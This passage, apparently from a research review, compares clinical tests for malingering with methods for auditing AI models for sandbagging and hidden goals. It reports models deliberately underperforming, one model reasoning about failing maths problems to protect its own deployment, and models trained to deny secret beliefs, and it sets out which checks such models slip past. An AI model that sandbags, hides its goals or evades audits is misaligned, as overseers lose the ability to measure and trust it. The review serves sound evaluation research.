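*Feigning Adult ADHD on a Comprehensive Neuropsychological Test Battery* (Becke, Tucha and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed comparison of tests. The researchers gave the same eight computerised tests to 57 adults with ADHD, 60 healthy controls and 151 students asked to fake ADHD. For each of 21 scores, they set a cut-off that at least 90% of the ADHD patients would pass, then counted how many of the students failed it. The number of wrong responses on a selective attention test worked best, catching 64.9% of the students.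 Missed targets on a long vigilance test caught 62.7%, and wrong responses on an inhibition test caught 16.1%. A task-switching test did worst, with detection rates as low as 0%.

The spread is large because the simulators performed badly on only some tests. They made many careless mistakes on the attention tests, presumably because that is how they imagined ADHD. On five of the measures, including both from the task-switching test, patients were more likely than simulators to have an impaired score. An embedded check can only catch people who fake on the test it is built into, and clinicians can't know in advance which tests people will choose.

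Becke and colleagues set their cut-offs and measured specificity in the same 57 patients, so the 90% specificity partly reflects how the cut-offs were chosen and may be lower in new patients. A single patient's result also shifts it by almost two percentage points. If the figures hold and, as clinicians estimate, about 20% of people assessed for adult ADHD perform non-credibly, a person who fails the best check has roughly a 62% probability of faking. Counting failures across several checks can improve on this.

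A check may also label a score invalid when it is not low enough to count as impaired, which researchers call the invalid-before-impaired paradox. Becke and colleagues seem to have avoided this, because they counted scores below the ninth percentile as impaired, and similar cut-offs for invalidity between the second and fourth percentiles worked almost as well.

In *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample*, embedded checks flagged signs of underperformance in 28.2% of adults undergoing an ADHD evaluation. Only about a tenth of those flagged also exaggerated their symptoms on questionnaires, so a check on performance can't replace a check on self-report.

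### Telling small models to underperform

Cacioli tested whether sandbagging models would score below chance, and published the predictions and analysis plan before collecting data. The pilot study used three small open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini). Each model answered 500 questions per subject in physics, law, psychology and economics under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 answers. Every question had ten options, so chance was 10%. The main instruction told the model to "deliberately underperform" and to act like a much weaker model.

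At least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject were predicted to score significantly below chance, which required a score of roughly 6% or less. None did, and the lowest score was Llama's 15.6% on law.

Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform and gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama began to favour the letters E and F, which together made up 58% of its answers, rather than avoiding correct answers. Cacioli measured this shift with normalised entropy, which is 1 if a model uses all ten letters equally often and 0 if it always gives the same one. Llama's fell from 0.977 to 0.793. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points when it was supposed to be underperforming.

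Scores did fall below chance when Cacioli instead asked for the option least likely to be correct. Qwen's accuracy fell to 2.4% on economics, and Phi's fell to 3.0% on economics and psychology. Qwen stayed slightly above chance on law, at 12%, and Llama never went below chance. So at least two of the models could avoid correct answers, but they didn't do so when given a general request to do badly.

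The ten-option format also makes the check harder to trigger. Suppose a model knows 19% of the answers and guesses the rest, for an honest score of about 27%, close to what Llama and Phi got on physics and law. If it avoids every answer it knows and still guesses the others, it will score about 8%, which isn't low enough to trigger the check. A model that can also recognise obviously wrong options could go lower, as the "least likely" results show. Still, the check works best on questions that the evaluee finds easy, so an auditor would do better with easy two-option questions, as in the TOMM.

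In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) rotated the answer options to test whether Llama preferred E and F because the benchmark happened to put tempting wrong answers there. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time with the original order and 49.9% after rotation, although the content of every option had moved, so tempting wrong answers did not explain the preference. With the rotated options, it got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

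The planned test for individual questions gave a less clear result. Cacioli had expected Llama to repeat the same letter on more than half of the questions after rotation, but it did so on only 37.3%. Llama's letter preference was stable overall but did not determine each answer. Entropy fell further in this study, to 0.681, than in the pilot, which used the same model and questions, so the size of the effect may depend on small details of the setup. Qwen and Phi again complied too little to test.

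*Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) then compared six instructions on two Llama models. The last column of the table shows the correlation between a question's difficulty and whether the model answered it correctly. A strongly negative value means the model still tended to get the same questions wrong as when it answered honestly, which suggests it was still processing the content.

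| Instruction | Accuracy (Llama-3-8B / 3.1-8B) | Normalised entropy | Difficulty correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 38.4% / 40.8% | 0.97 / 0.98 | – |
| Vague adversarial instruction | 29.9% / 32.6% | 0.92 / 0.92 | −0.57 / −0.58 |
| Deliberately underperform | 21.7% / 22.3% | 0.70 / 0.60 | −0.37 / −0.36 |
| Imitate a less capable model | 14.2% / 18.5% | 0.53 / 0.50 | −0.18 / −0.29 |
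| Give a wrong answer | 13.5% / 18.2% | 0.86 / 0.84 | −0.12 / −0.27 |
| Find the correct answer, then avoid it | 9.9% / 12.8% | 0.01 / 0.20 | 0.07 / −0.01 |
| Pick the least likely answer | 16.9% / 18.4% | 0.80 / 0.62 | −0.17 / −0.22 |

The surprising result came from the two-step instruction to find the correct answer and then avoid it, which is what a below-chance malingerer does. The models answered with the letter I 99.9% and 87.4% of the time. They also always answered I when the prompt contained no question, so they had apparently stopped using the content. Their scores were close to 10%, which is what an examiner would expect from someone who knows nothing. Cacioli tested only one two-step instruction, so it isn't clear that the number of steps was the cause.

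These studies suggest that auditors should look at the distribution of answers as well as the score. But the unusual distributions all came from small Llama models following explicit instructions. Nobody has measured how often other unusual prompts would produce similar distributions in a model that isn't sandbagging. Such instructions are common in this field. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that the study that introduced the term "sandbagging" also told its model when to give wrong answers, and an instructed model may not behave like one that underperforms for its own reasons.

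### Larger models do score below chance

Cacioli left open whether larger models would behave differently. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked two large commercial models to answer 250 four-option questions at a given percentage of their ability, and found that they did behave differently.

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
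|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | – |

Neither model could reliably produce a target score. Both stayed near their normal score when asked for a moderate drop, and fell much too far when asked for a larger one. A score of 1.2% is three correct answers out of 250, which is practically impossible without knowing which answers to avoid.

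Gan and colleagues also worked out how low a model can score without using its knowledge. Suppose that letter *c* is the correct answer to a share *p<sub>c</sub>* of the questions, and that a model gives that letter a share *q<sub>c</sub>* of the time without regard to which answer is correct. Its expected accuracy is

$$E[a] = \sum_c p_c q_c \ge \min_c p_c$$

The worst such strategy is to always give the letter that is least often correct, which here was D, the answer to 23.7% of the questions. This is a better threshold than 25% because it allows for the kind of letter preference that Cacioli found. It is still an expected value, so an auditor also has to allow for luck. Claude's 22.4% is only about three correct answers below the threshold, which could be luck, but Gemini's 12.8% is too low for luck to explain.

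A model can score above the threshold and still be underperforming deliberately. When Gan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer as a beginner student, its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 32.0%. That is still above chance, and its answers were spread almost evenly over the four letters (normalised entropy of about 0.99), so both the below-chance check and the entropy check would have missed the underperformance. The clinical pattern seems to hold at this scale. A below-chance score is strong evidence of deliberate underperformance, but a test-taker can underperform badly without producing one.

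The pattern of errors can also suggest deliberate underperformance. Gan and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a weaker one to an adjustable degree, which let them bring its score to within about two percentage points of a target. When they matched its overall accuracy to the weaker model's, it still answered 41% of the hardest third of questions correctly, compared with 15% for the weaker model, and it missed more of the easy ones. It also gave the same letter for 46% of its answers, while no ordinary model in the comparison gave any letter more than 30% of the time. These are embedded checks in the clinical sense, because an auditor can score them from a benchmark run for another purpose.

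These checks, like embedded checks for people, work only on some tests. In tasks where the model had to call a software tool, there was no answer letter to favour, and its errors closely resembled the weaker model's. Two people who sorted the models' multiple-choice mistakes by type also found no difference between the models.

### Adding noise to a model

Auditors can make small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and see whether its test score rises. This check, which has no human counterpart, was used by Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. The changes should lower the score of a model that isn't deliberately underperforming. If a model is, they might disrupt the underperformance before they disrupt the ability, and the score would rise.

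They increased the noise in 100 small steps, repeated this with five random patterns, and divided the best score by the score without noise. Models that were trying their best had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. Sandbagging models had ratios between 1.18 and 10.3, whether they were told to underperform or were password-locked. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right 96% of the time on models it had not seen.

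Tice and colleagues also tried the method on a model that nobody had told to underperform. Mistral Large was supposed to do its best on maths problems, but came across a note saying that a model that did too well would not be deployed. It got 66.6% of 30 problems right, and some of its written reasoning described answering wrongly to protect its deployment. With noise, two versions of the model got all 30 right and no longer mentioned the note. This case is more realistic than the others, but it involves only one model and a very small test.

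The ratio may make the method look better than it is. A model that starts at 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11, while one that starts at 5% needs only to reach 10% to have a ratio of 2. Tice and colleagues compared sandbagging models with the same models doing their best, and the models doing their best generally started from much higher scores. An auditor usually has the harder task of telling a sandbagging model from one that is actually weak.

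The results were much weaker when Taylor and colleagues tried a version of noise injection on the sandbagging models from their auditing game. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they weren't, whereas models with simple instructions to underperform had typically shown ratios of about 2. The difference between the two averages was statistically significant, but the individual results overlapped heavily. Scores often rose a little even after the researchers had stopped the sandbagging by supplying the password. Noise injection therefore seems to work best on the kinds of sandbagging that are easiest to create, and the researchers judged it unreliable for detection.

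### What worked in the auditing game

The two sandbagging models in that game, Cedar and Oak, were hard to catch because their makers had trained them to copy a real weaker model. Cedar underperformed on many tasks and made the same sort of mistakes as the weaker model, with no visible sign of intent. After up to 160 person-hours without access to training, the investigators wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar." In an earlier practice game, where the sandbagging was cruder and the harmless models had no strange habits, they caught one of two sandbagging models and accused no harmless ones.

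One of the models that the investigators falsely accused was called Yew. It was an exact copy of the weaker model they used as a trusted reference, plus extra layers that only made it look larger. They expected a large model to be capable, so they mistook its ordinary failures for deliberate ones. A clinician can make the same mistake by overestimating how well a patient functioned before an injury.

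Most of the early errors came from judging models by whether they improved when the prompt changed. The investigators tried many prompts, including some that shouldn't help an honest model, such as Bible verses. Harmless models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, and different models responded to different prompts. Probes, simple classifiers that detect a property such as deception from a model's internal activity, did better. They gave consistently high readings for Cedar. But they also reacted to harmless double negatives, and the investigators didn't trust them enough to change their verdict.

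The best method was to train the model briefly on one correct worked answer. The reasoning is that a single example can't teach a weak model much, but may be enough to make a sandbagging model use an ability it already has. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the investigators correctly changed their verdict. They also correctly cleared one harmless model. But they ran out of time to train Oak on hacking exercises, the only kind of task where it sandbagged, and wrongly dropped their suspicion of it. Two of their five final verdicts were correct. A later test showed that one example would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points. Training it on other tasks made almost no difference, so an auditor would need to train a model on the kind of task where it sandbags.

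Even this method raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging. One such model gained ten points on a science test, and most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using training mainly to recover a model's full performance, not to decide whether it was sandbagging. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack needs its real score more than an explanation for the low one. Clinicians can't train a claimant to stop faking and then measure the claimant's real ability.

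The recommendation depends on having correct answers to train on, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. A more capable model might also perform well whenever it recognised training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. Password-locked models have no reason to do this, so they may be easier to unlock than a model that is protecting a goal.

All of these checks work only when the test-taker scores lower than they should. A parent who hides a drinking problem in a custody dispute can get full marks on the TOMM, and a model that hides a goal but not its abilities would pass every check. For example, the Claude model that Anthropic trained to exploit its reward model had no reason to do badly on an ability test.

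## Checking what evaluees say about themselves

A clinician usually has to ask parents about their drinking to find out about it, and a parent in a custody dispute has a reason to lie. Psychologists therefore add questions that help show whether to believe the other answers. A check on whether reported symptoms are credible is called a symptom validity test. Other checks are meant to detect people who deny having any problems, which is closer to what an auditor needs for a model that hides a goal.

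### Three kinds of validity scale

The MMPI-3 is the current version of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that clinicians use widely in forensic work. It has 335 true-or-false statements, and a scale is a group of statements scored together. Pearson's brochure, *A New Norm*, lists 52 scales, ten of which measure validity. These ten belong to three families, illustrated here with invented statements.

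| Family | Invented pair of statements | Suspicious answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent answering | "I sleep well most nights." / "Most nights I have trouble sleeping." | True to both, or false to both |
| Over-reporting | "My legs go numb whenever it rains." / "I have forgotten what my parents look like." | True to both |
| Under-reporting | "I have never been irritated with a friend." / "I have never put off a chore." | True to both |

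People who answer at random contradict themselves in both directions, while people who mark every statement "true" do so in only one. The MMPI-3 has a scale for each pattern and a third scale that combines the two. Clinicians also count unanswered statements.

The five over-reporting scales differ mainly in whom they compare the person with. *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace*, a 2025 article that used the previous version of the test, defines them. One scale counts answers that are rare in the general population. A severely ill patient may honestly give many of those, so another counts answers that are rare even among psychiatric patients. A third counts physical symptoms that are rare among medical patients. Of the other two, one covers physical and cognitive complaints typical of exaggeration, and the other covers exaggerated memory problems.

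The two under-reporting scales are Uncommon Virtues (L), which detects denial of ordinary shortcomings, and Adjustment Validity (K), which detects claims of being unrealistically well adjusted.

Clinicians read the validity scales before the scales that describe symptoms or personality. If the validity scales show that the answers can't be trusted, a low depression score is not evidence that the person isn't depressed. It also makes sense to rule out inconsistent answering before judging whether someone is exaggerating. On a scale of 20 statements that hardly anyone marks true, a person answering at random will mark about ten of them true and look like an extreme exaggerator.

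An invalid result also casts doubt on other questionnaires from the same assessment. Holmes, Whitman and colleagues (2024) note in *Do MMPI-3 Validity Scale Findings Generalize to Concurrently Administered Measures?* that over-reporting and under-reporting detected by earlier versions of the MMPI carried over to other self-report measures.

A high score doesn't show that the distortion was intentional. University of Minnesota Press' *MMPI-2 Training Slides* (2015) list unintentional causes of both over-reporting and under-reporting. A very distressed person looking for help may over-report, and someone who is psychologically defensive or wants approval may under-report.

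The over-reporting scales seem to work less well on real claimants than you would expect from their headline figures. Mazza, Orrù and colleagues (2019), in *Indicators to distinguish symptom accentuators from symptom producers*, cite a meta-analysis in which the memory-complaint scale detected 93% of feigned mental disorders at a cut-off of 80. (The average person scores 50, and the standard deviation is 10.) They also tested 132 Italians involved in injury lawsuits. Two experts had sorted these claimants by whether their records, behaviour and reported difficulties fitted their diagnosis. The average score was 62 for claimants judged consistent, 71 for those judged to be exaggerating, and 82 for those judged to be inventing symptoms. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 56% of the last group would have reached 80. The experts may have misjudged some people, but the gap between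 56% and 93% is too large to ignore.

### High specificity at the cost of sensitivity

An interviewer can also compare what people report with how they behave during the interview. The Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms does this as part of a fixed list of questions, which has 172 items in the second edition (SIRS-2). Some ask about rare or absurd symptoms, or about symptoms that seldom occur together. Others show whether a person claims an implausible number of symptoms or calls too many of them unbearable.

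The SIRS-2 was meant to wrongly flag fewer honest people than the original. In a comparison that Mazza, Orrù and colleagues cite, its specificity was 94.3%, up from 92.0%, but its sensitivity among forensic patients fell from 47.4% to 36.8%. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 evaluees are feigning. The original interview would detect about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 64 honest people. The SIRS-2 would wrongly flag about 18 fewer honest people, but it would also miss about 21 more feigners.

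That may be a good trade when the result could help convict someone. But a positive result is hardly more informative than before, with a likelihood ratio of 6.5 instead of 5.9, and a negative result is less so. If 20% of evaluees are feigning, there is still a 14% chance that someone who passes the SIRS-2 is feigning.

Other estimates are much more favourable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2013) report in *Detection of malingering* that the manual gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97.5%. Their own Chinese version caught 17 of 20 people whom forensic experts suspected of malingering and flagged no honest participants. It did less well with students pretending to be mentally ill. The paper's text gives a sensitivity of 20% for this group, but its counts show that the test caught 24 of 40, or 60%.

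Specialists disagree about whether the revision was an improvement. Palo Alto University's *SIRS-2 Not as Useful as SIRS for Identifying Feigned Psychopathology* describes a study in which the two editions agreed in only 54% of cases. Tylicki, Tarescavage and colleagues (2018), in *Comparability of Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms (SIRS)*, studied disability claimants and criminal defendants whom the original had classed as feigning. Those whom the SIRS-2 cleared still had signs of over-reporting on the MMPI, so the SIRS-2 was probably wrong to clear at least some of them. *A Detailed Analysis of SIRS Versus SIRS-2 Critiques* defends the SIRS-2 and questions the methods of three critical studies. One weakness of the study with 54% agreement is that its researchers considered their sample inadequate for identifying a group of genuine patients, without which they could not measure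 specificity reliably.

### Under-reporting

The scales for under-reporting use claims that are flattering but unlikely to be true. *Use of mouse-tracking software to detect faking-good behavior on personality questionnaires* describes the three in the MMPI-2, the previous full-length version of the test. The L scale has 15 fairly transparent statements about small moral failings that nearly everyone has. The K scale has 30 subtler ones about emotional control, such as whether criticism hurts. The S scale has 50, including "I have never felt better in my life than I do now," and is used to detect people who present themselves as both virtuous and extremely well adjusted.

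Some people really have never felt better. Being irritated with a friend is so common that denying it is suspicious, but plenty of people are calm, take criticism well and are happy with their lives. When they answer honestly, they give many of the same answers as someone hiding a problem, and the K and S scales can't distinguish the two.

In *Identifying positive impression management using the MMPI-2 and the MMPI-2-RF* (2023), Picard, Aparcero and colleagues combined 27 studies of how well the tests' scales separate under-reporters from honest people. On average, under-reporters scored higher by 1.30 standard deviations on L, 1.23 on S and 1.01 on K, but the two groups still overlap a good deal. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that passes 90% of honest people would catch about 51% of under-reporters with L and 39% with K. The shorter MMPI-2-RF did about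 equally well. Picard and colleagues advise clinicians to interpret scores conservatively because defensiveness raises them only modestly.

There is less evidence for the MMPI-3. In *CAT-PD and MMPI-3 Validity Scales Detect Simulated Overreporting and Underreporting* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 484 students and online participants to answer honestly, over-report or under-report. Faking raised scores on the relevant scales by 1.04 to 4.87 standard deviations. The participants had no real problem to hide, and faked because the researchers asked them to.

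In *Self-deception in forensic self-reports*, Arce, Fariña and colleagues (2025) compared 223 Spanish parents in custody disputes with 100 parents from intact families. They set each cut-off at the average score of people who had under-reported in earlier research.

| Scale | Custody disputes flagged | Intact families flagged |
|---|---|---|
| K | 52% | 27% |
| S | 45% | 16% |
| Social desirability | 31% | 9% |
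| Positive mental health | 18% | 18% |

More than a quarter of the ordinary parents failed the K scale, although they were volunteers with no case to win. The positive mental health scale didn't separate the groups at all.

The study calls 52% the sensitivity of K, but it is the share of all litigants who were flagged, and Arce and colleagues think that only about a third of litigants under-report. If a third do, and honest litigants fail K as often as ordinary parents (27%), K would have to catch about 101% of under-reporters to flag 52% of all litigants. That is impossible, so either under-reporting is more common than they think, or honest parents fail K more often when a court is assessing them. In the second case, 27% understates the false alarm rate among the people clinicians actually test.

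Under-reporting isn't always deliberate. Psychologists distinguish impression management, which is conscious, from self-deception, in which people believe their own flattering account. The difference matters in court because only impression management is false testimony. Arce and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by comparing obvious symptoms of mental illness with subtle ones. Litigants flagged by any of the scales reported fewer obvious symptoms than the other litigants, but more subtle ones on four of the five measures. (These directions come from the study's averages. Its text states the opposite.) Arce and colleagues conclude that people were controlling the answers they could recognise as damaging. This is suggestive, but an honest parent in good mental health would also report few obvious symptoms.

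### Models' reports of their own confidence

Cacioli's *Before You Interpret the Profile* (April 2026) adapted the clinical scales to a simple kind of self-report, a model's confidence in its own answers. Cacioli gave 20 models 524 questions each. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct. Cacioli then calculated six indices named after MMPI scales.

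| Index | What it measures |
|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers that the model keeps |
| K | Share of wrong answers that it bets on |
| F | Share of answers withdrawn on questions where at least 85% of models keep theirs |
| Fp | Share of correct answers that it withdraws |
| RBS | Withdrawal rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones |
| TRIN | Share of decisions that are the model's more common choice, keep or withdraw |

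A model with a high L stands by its mistakes, much like a person who denies ordinary faults. Some other parallels are loose. For example, the clinical RBS scale measures exaggerated memory complaints, which have little to do with withdrawing the wrong answers.

Cacioli classed four models as invalid, meaning that nobody should interpret their confidence, and two more as borderline. One of the four, a reasoning version of Qwen, kept 97.4% of its wrong answers and withdrew them hardly more often than correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 withdrew about 49% of its wrong answers and 18% of its correct ones. Among the 16 models that were not invalid, the correlation between keeping an answer and being correct was weak, averaging 0.18, though it was statistically significant in 14 of them.

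DeepSeek-R1 was the clearest outlier, with a correlation of −0.80. It tended to withdraw correct answers and keep wrong ones, while betting on both. Cacioli describes the confidence of invalid models as containing little or no information, but a correlation of −0.80 is very informative when reversed, like a below-chance score on a memory test. However, the published counts for this model cover only 248 of the 524 questions, so missing replies may have distorted the result. The other three invalid models had correlations close to zero.

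The cut-offs also need improvement. Cacioli flagged the small model Gemma 1B because it withdrew correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. In the study's simulations, random answering typically moved this difference by about seven points in either direction. A simulated model that kept 80% of its answers at random passed as valid, although its choices contained no information.

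Cacioli found that two underlying dimensions accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the indices, and compared them to over-reporting and under-reporting in people. Some of this structure comes from how the indices are defined. Questions on which most models keep their answers are largely ones they get right, so F and Fp, which had a correlation of 0.99, measure nearly the same thing.

Cacioli makes no claim about motive, but suggests that training on human ratings may work like coaching, because people prefer confident answers. Four Gemini models each kept 91% to 97% of their wrong answers, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. For 12 of the 20 models, the profile also differed depending on whether the model made its choices before or after answering.

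Confidence is an unusually easy kind of self-report to check because the auditor has an answer key. There isn't one for a model's goals.

### Establishing that a model is lying

Researchers need examples of lies to test a lie detector. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. By this definition, a model trained to claim that the sky is green might not be lying, because it might have come to believe the claim or might have learned to produce the words without any belief about the sky.

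The study, published by AISI in June 2026, reviewed seven families of model organisms from earlier research. For most of them, Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence that the models believed what they were supposed to be hiding. *AuditBench* had checked only behaviour, as had the work on the sandbagging game. If a lie detector fails on one of these models, the detector may be bad, or the model may not have been lying.

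They therefore trained 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some secretly believed that the user was a woman, others that the user was a man. Another type deliberately did badly on maths questions in English but not in other languages. The rest had one of four behaviours adapted from *AuditBench*, such as inventing academic citations. To make each model, the researchers wrote instructions describing the secret and had the original Qwen follow them while answering about 2,000 questions. A second AI system lightly edited the answers, and the researchers then trained Qwen on them without the instructions. The finished model discussed the secret in its written reasoning and denied it in its answers.

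Cooney and colleagues checked for the beliefs in two ways. They discarded any reply whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But the models had learned to write such reasoning during training, so it might have been imitation. The researchers therefore also gave them unfamiliar tasks where the belief would matter without anyone asking about it. One task was to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender.

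Among the models with a secret about gender, the older Qwen used the expected gender in 60% of such tasks and the newer one in 78%. Even a model with a firm belief wouldn't reach 100%, because it can often give a neutral answer. An earlier model that was supposed to believe the user was a woman had assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. On 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

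This is good evidence by the field's standards, but it is partly circular. Proving that a model believes something it denies is a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method can detect.

### How well lie detectors worked

Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors. One was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the conversation, including the model's written reasoning, and rated how likely it was that the model had lied. Another asked the model 50 unrelated yes/no questions after the suspect answer and used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to classify that answer. The other two were probes, one of which used the model's internal activity as it answered the question "did you lie in the last message?"

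They first tested the detectors on models instructed to lie. The test used general knowledge questions that each model could answer correctly, with 64 prompts encouraging honesty and 64 encouraging lies. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for guessing.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between their performance and a general index of capability. The index doesn't simply track size, since Llama-3.3-70B ranked below a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters. The judge that read reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.53 on that Llama model and 0.92 on the Qwen model. Its lowest scores were all on older Llama and Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning before answering, so some of its improvement probably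 comes from having more to read.

The detectors did much worse on the 13 models trained to lie.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Existing probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained models, but its advantage is partly artificial because the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the written reasoning. A model whose reasoning never mentioned its secret would be much harder for the judge to catch.

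Training was not the only cause of the decline. When an ordinary Qwen model was instructed to keep the same secret about gender, the existing probe and the unrelated questions still scored close to chance, so they apparently don't work on this sort of lie at all. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that test, so its lower score on the trained models seems to come from the training.

Cut-offs were another problem. The existing probe scored a lie higher than an honest answer about 75% of the time, yet its balanced accuracy was only 0.52. The researchers had set the cut-off so that 1% of ordinary replies would exceed it, which worked poorly for the trained models. Clinicians have the same problem when they apply general norms to parents in custody cases.

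Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that lie detectors can be one of several useful auditing tools. They consider it far out of reach for detectors to support claims such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. The results may also be optimistic, because nobody had trained these models to evade the detectors. Cooney and colleagues also point out that a model could have a bad goal without being aware of it, in which case it would pass even a perfect lie detector, as a self-deceiving parent would.

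### False confessions

An auditor can also ask a model directly whether it sandbags. Cooney and colleagues put 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging to models that nobody had trained to sandbag. Llama-3.3-70B gave false confessions on three questions, saying that it imitated a weaker model on tests, strategically underperformed on some tests, and sandbagged only on hacking exercises when it had tools. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave false confessions on six. Gemma 3 27B and both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models gave none.

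These errors can make a confession worthless as evidence even when it is true. Oak, one of the sandbagging models from the auditing game, underperformed only on hacking exercises and admitted this when questioned. But Llama-3.3-70B, the model Oak was built from, describes itself the same way without any training to sandbag. All five sandbagging models in the comparison admitted to strategic underperformance, but so did both ordinary Llama models, so an auditor who questioned only the sandbagging models would have counted five successes without learning that ordinary models confess too.

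Llama also did badly on 22 questions about hidden objectives. The paper counts four false confessions from the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, though it lists five. The model said yes when asked if it had a hidden objective and no when asked if it had a secret one. This contradiction would count towards the inconsistency score on the MMPI. The researchers put the same questions to a version of Llama trained to exploit a reward model, as in Anthropic's earlier experiment with Claude. It gave the same pair of answers, and then falsely claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world.

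False confessions are much more common in some models than in others. When asked about the four behaviours from *AuditBench*, Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two ordinary Qwen models did so 0% to 2.5% of the time. Many published auditing experiments use Llama-3.3-70B, including most of the sandbagging and *AuditBench* work. An auditor who wants to use a confession as evidence should at least ask the same questions of a version of the model from before the suspect training, and word each question in several ways.

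### Why a spotless self-description means little

The clinical scales depend on norms. The MMPI-3's norms come from 1,620 people, half of them women, and Pearson also supplies comparison data from medical, psychiatric and forensic settings. Cacioli used 20 models, several from the same developers, and calls the resulting cut-offs provisional.

An under-reporting scale for language models would need different statements as well as more models. A person who claims never to have been irritated with a friend is probably lying or mistaken, but the same claim from a model might be true. The statements would need to cover failings that nearly all models have, such as making up a reference or changing an answer when a user objects. A model that denied all of these failings would be suspect for roughly the same reason as a person who claims implausible virtue.

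Developers also train models towards approved answers. A parent may have been brought up to be modest or polite, but nobody has rewarded the parent thousands of times for giving a psychologist the right answers. A harmless model will normally deny having a hidden objective, and so will a model trained to conceal one. Suppose that 98% of harmless models and 99% of models with a hidden objective deny it. A denial would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.01, and an auditor who had put the probability of a hidden objective at 10% would leave it almost unchanged.

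A good under-reporting scale might still miss a hidden goal. Such scales work on people largely because those who hide one fault tend to hide others, which is why people who under-report on the MMPI also tend to under-report on other questionnaires. A model's dishonesty can be much narrower. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to deny knowing the user's gender, but expected it to answer honestly when asked whether it knew the user's age or hair colour. Such a model could admit to every ordinary failing on a questionnaire and lie only about its secret.

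Auditors can check some denials better by testing the model's behaviour. If a model says that its maths performance doesn't depend on the language of the question, they can give it the same problems in English and Spanish and compare the scores. This only works if they already suspect the right behaviour, because asking a general question about hidden goals doesn't tell them which one to test.

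## Finding out whether a detection method works

To measure how accurate a check is, researchers need to try it on evaluees they already know to be deceptive or honest. Successful malingerers don't identify themselves, so clinicians either ask volunteers to fake symptoms or use other evidence to sort real claimants into malingering and honest groups. AI researchers have mostly done the equivalent of asking volunteers.

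### Simulation and known-groups studies

In a simulation study, researchers ask volunteers to fake an illness and compare them with honest people, ideally patients who have the illness. The researchers know who is faking because they gave the instructions. But a volunteer has no lawsuit to win and loses nothing by being caught, so may fake more crudely than a real claimant would.

In a known-groups study, researchers sort real claimants or defendants into probable fakers and probable honest patients, using evidence other than the check they are evaluating. These people have real motives, but the researchers may sort some of them wrongly.

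Errors in sorting people into feigning and honest groups can make a check look worse or better than it is. Many researchers have sorted people with the Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms. *Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics* (De Marchi and Balboni, 2018) cites a meta-analysis that put the interview's sensitivity at 49% and its specificity at 95%. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 defendants are feigning. The interview would correctly label 147 of them as feigning, but it would also label 35 honest people as feigning and the other 153 feigners as honest. Judged against these labels, a new check that never made a mistake would seem to have a sensitivity of 81% (147 of the 182 people labelled as feigning) and a specificity of 81% (665 of the 818 labelled as honest).

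A new check that made exactly the same mistakes as the interview would look perfect when compared with it, even though it would miss half of all feigners. This is a practical concern because scores on the interview correlate with scores on several of the tests that researchers have used it to validate, as De Marchi and Balboni point out.

### The same tests in both designs

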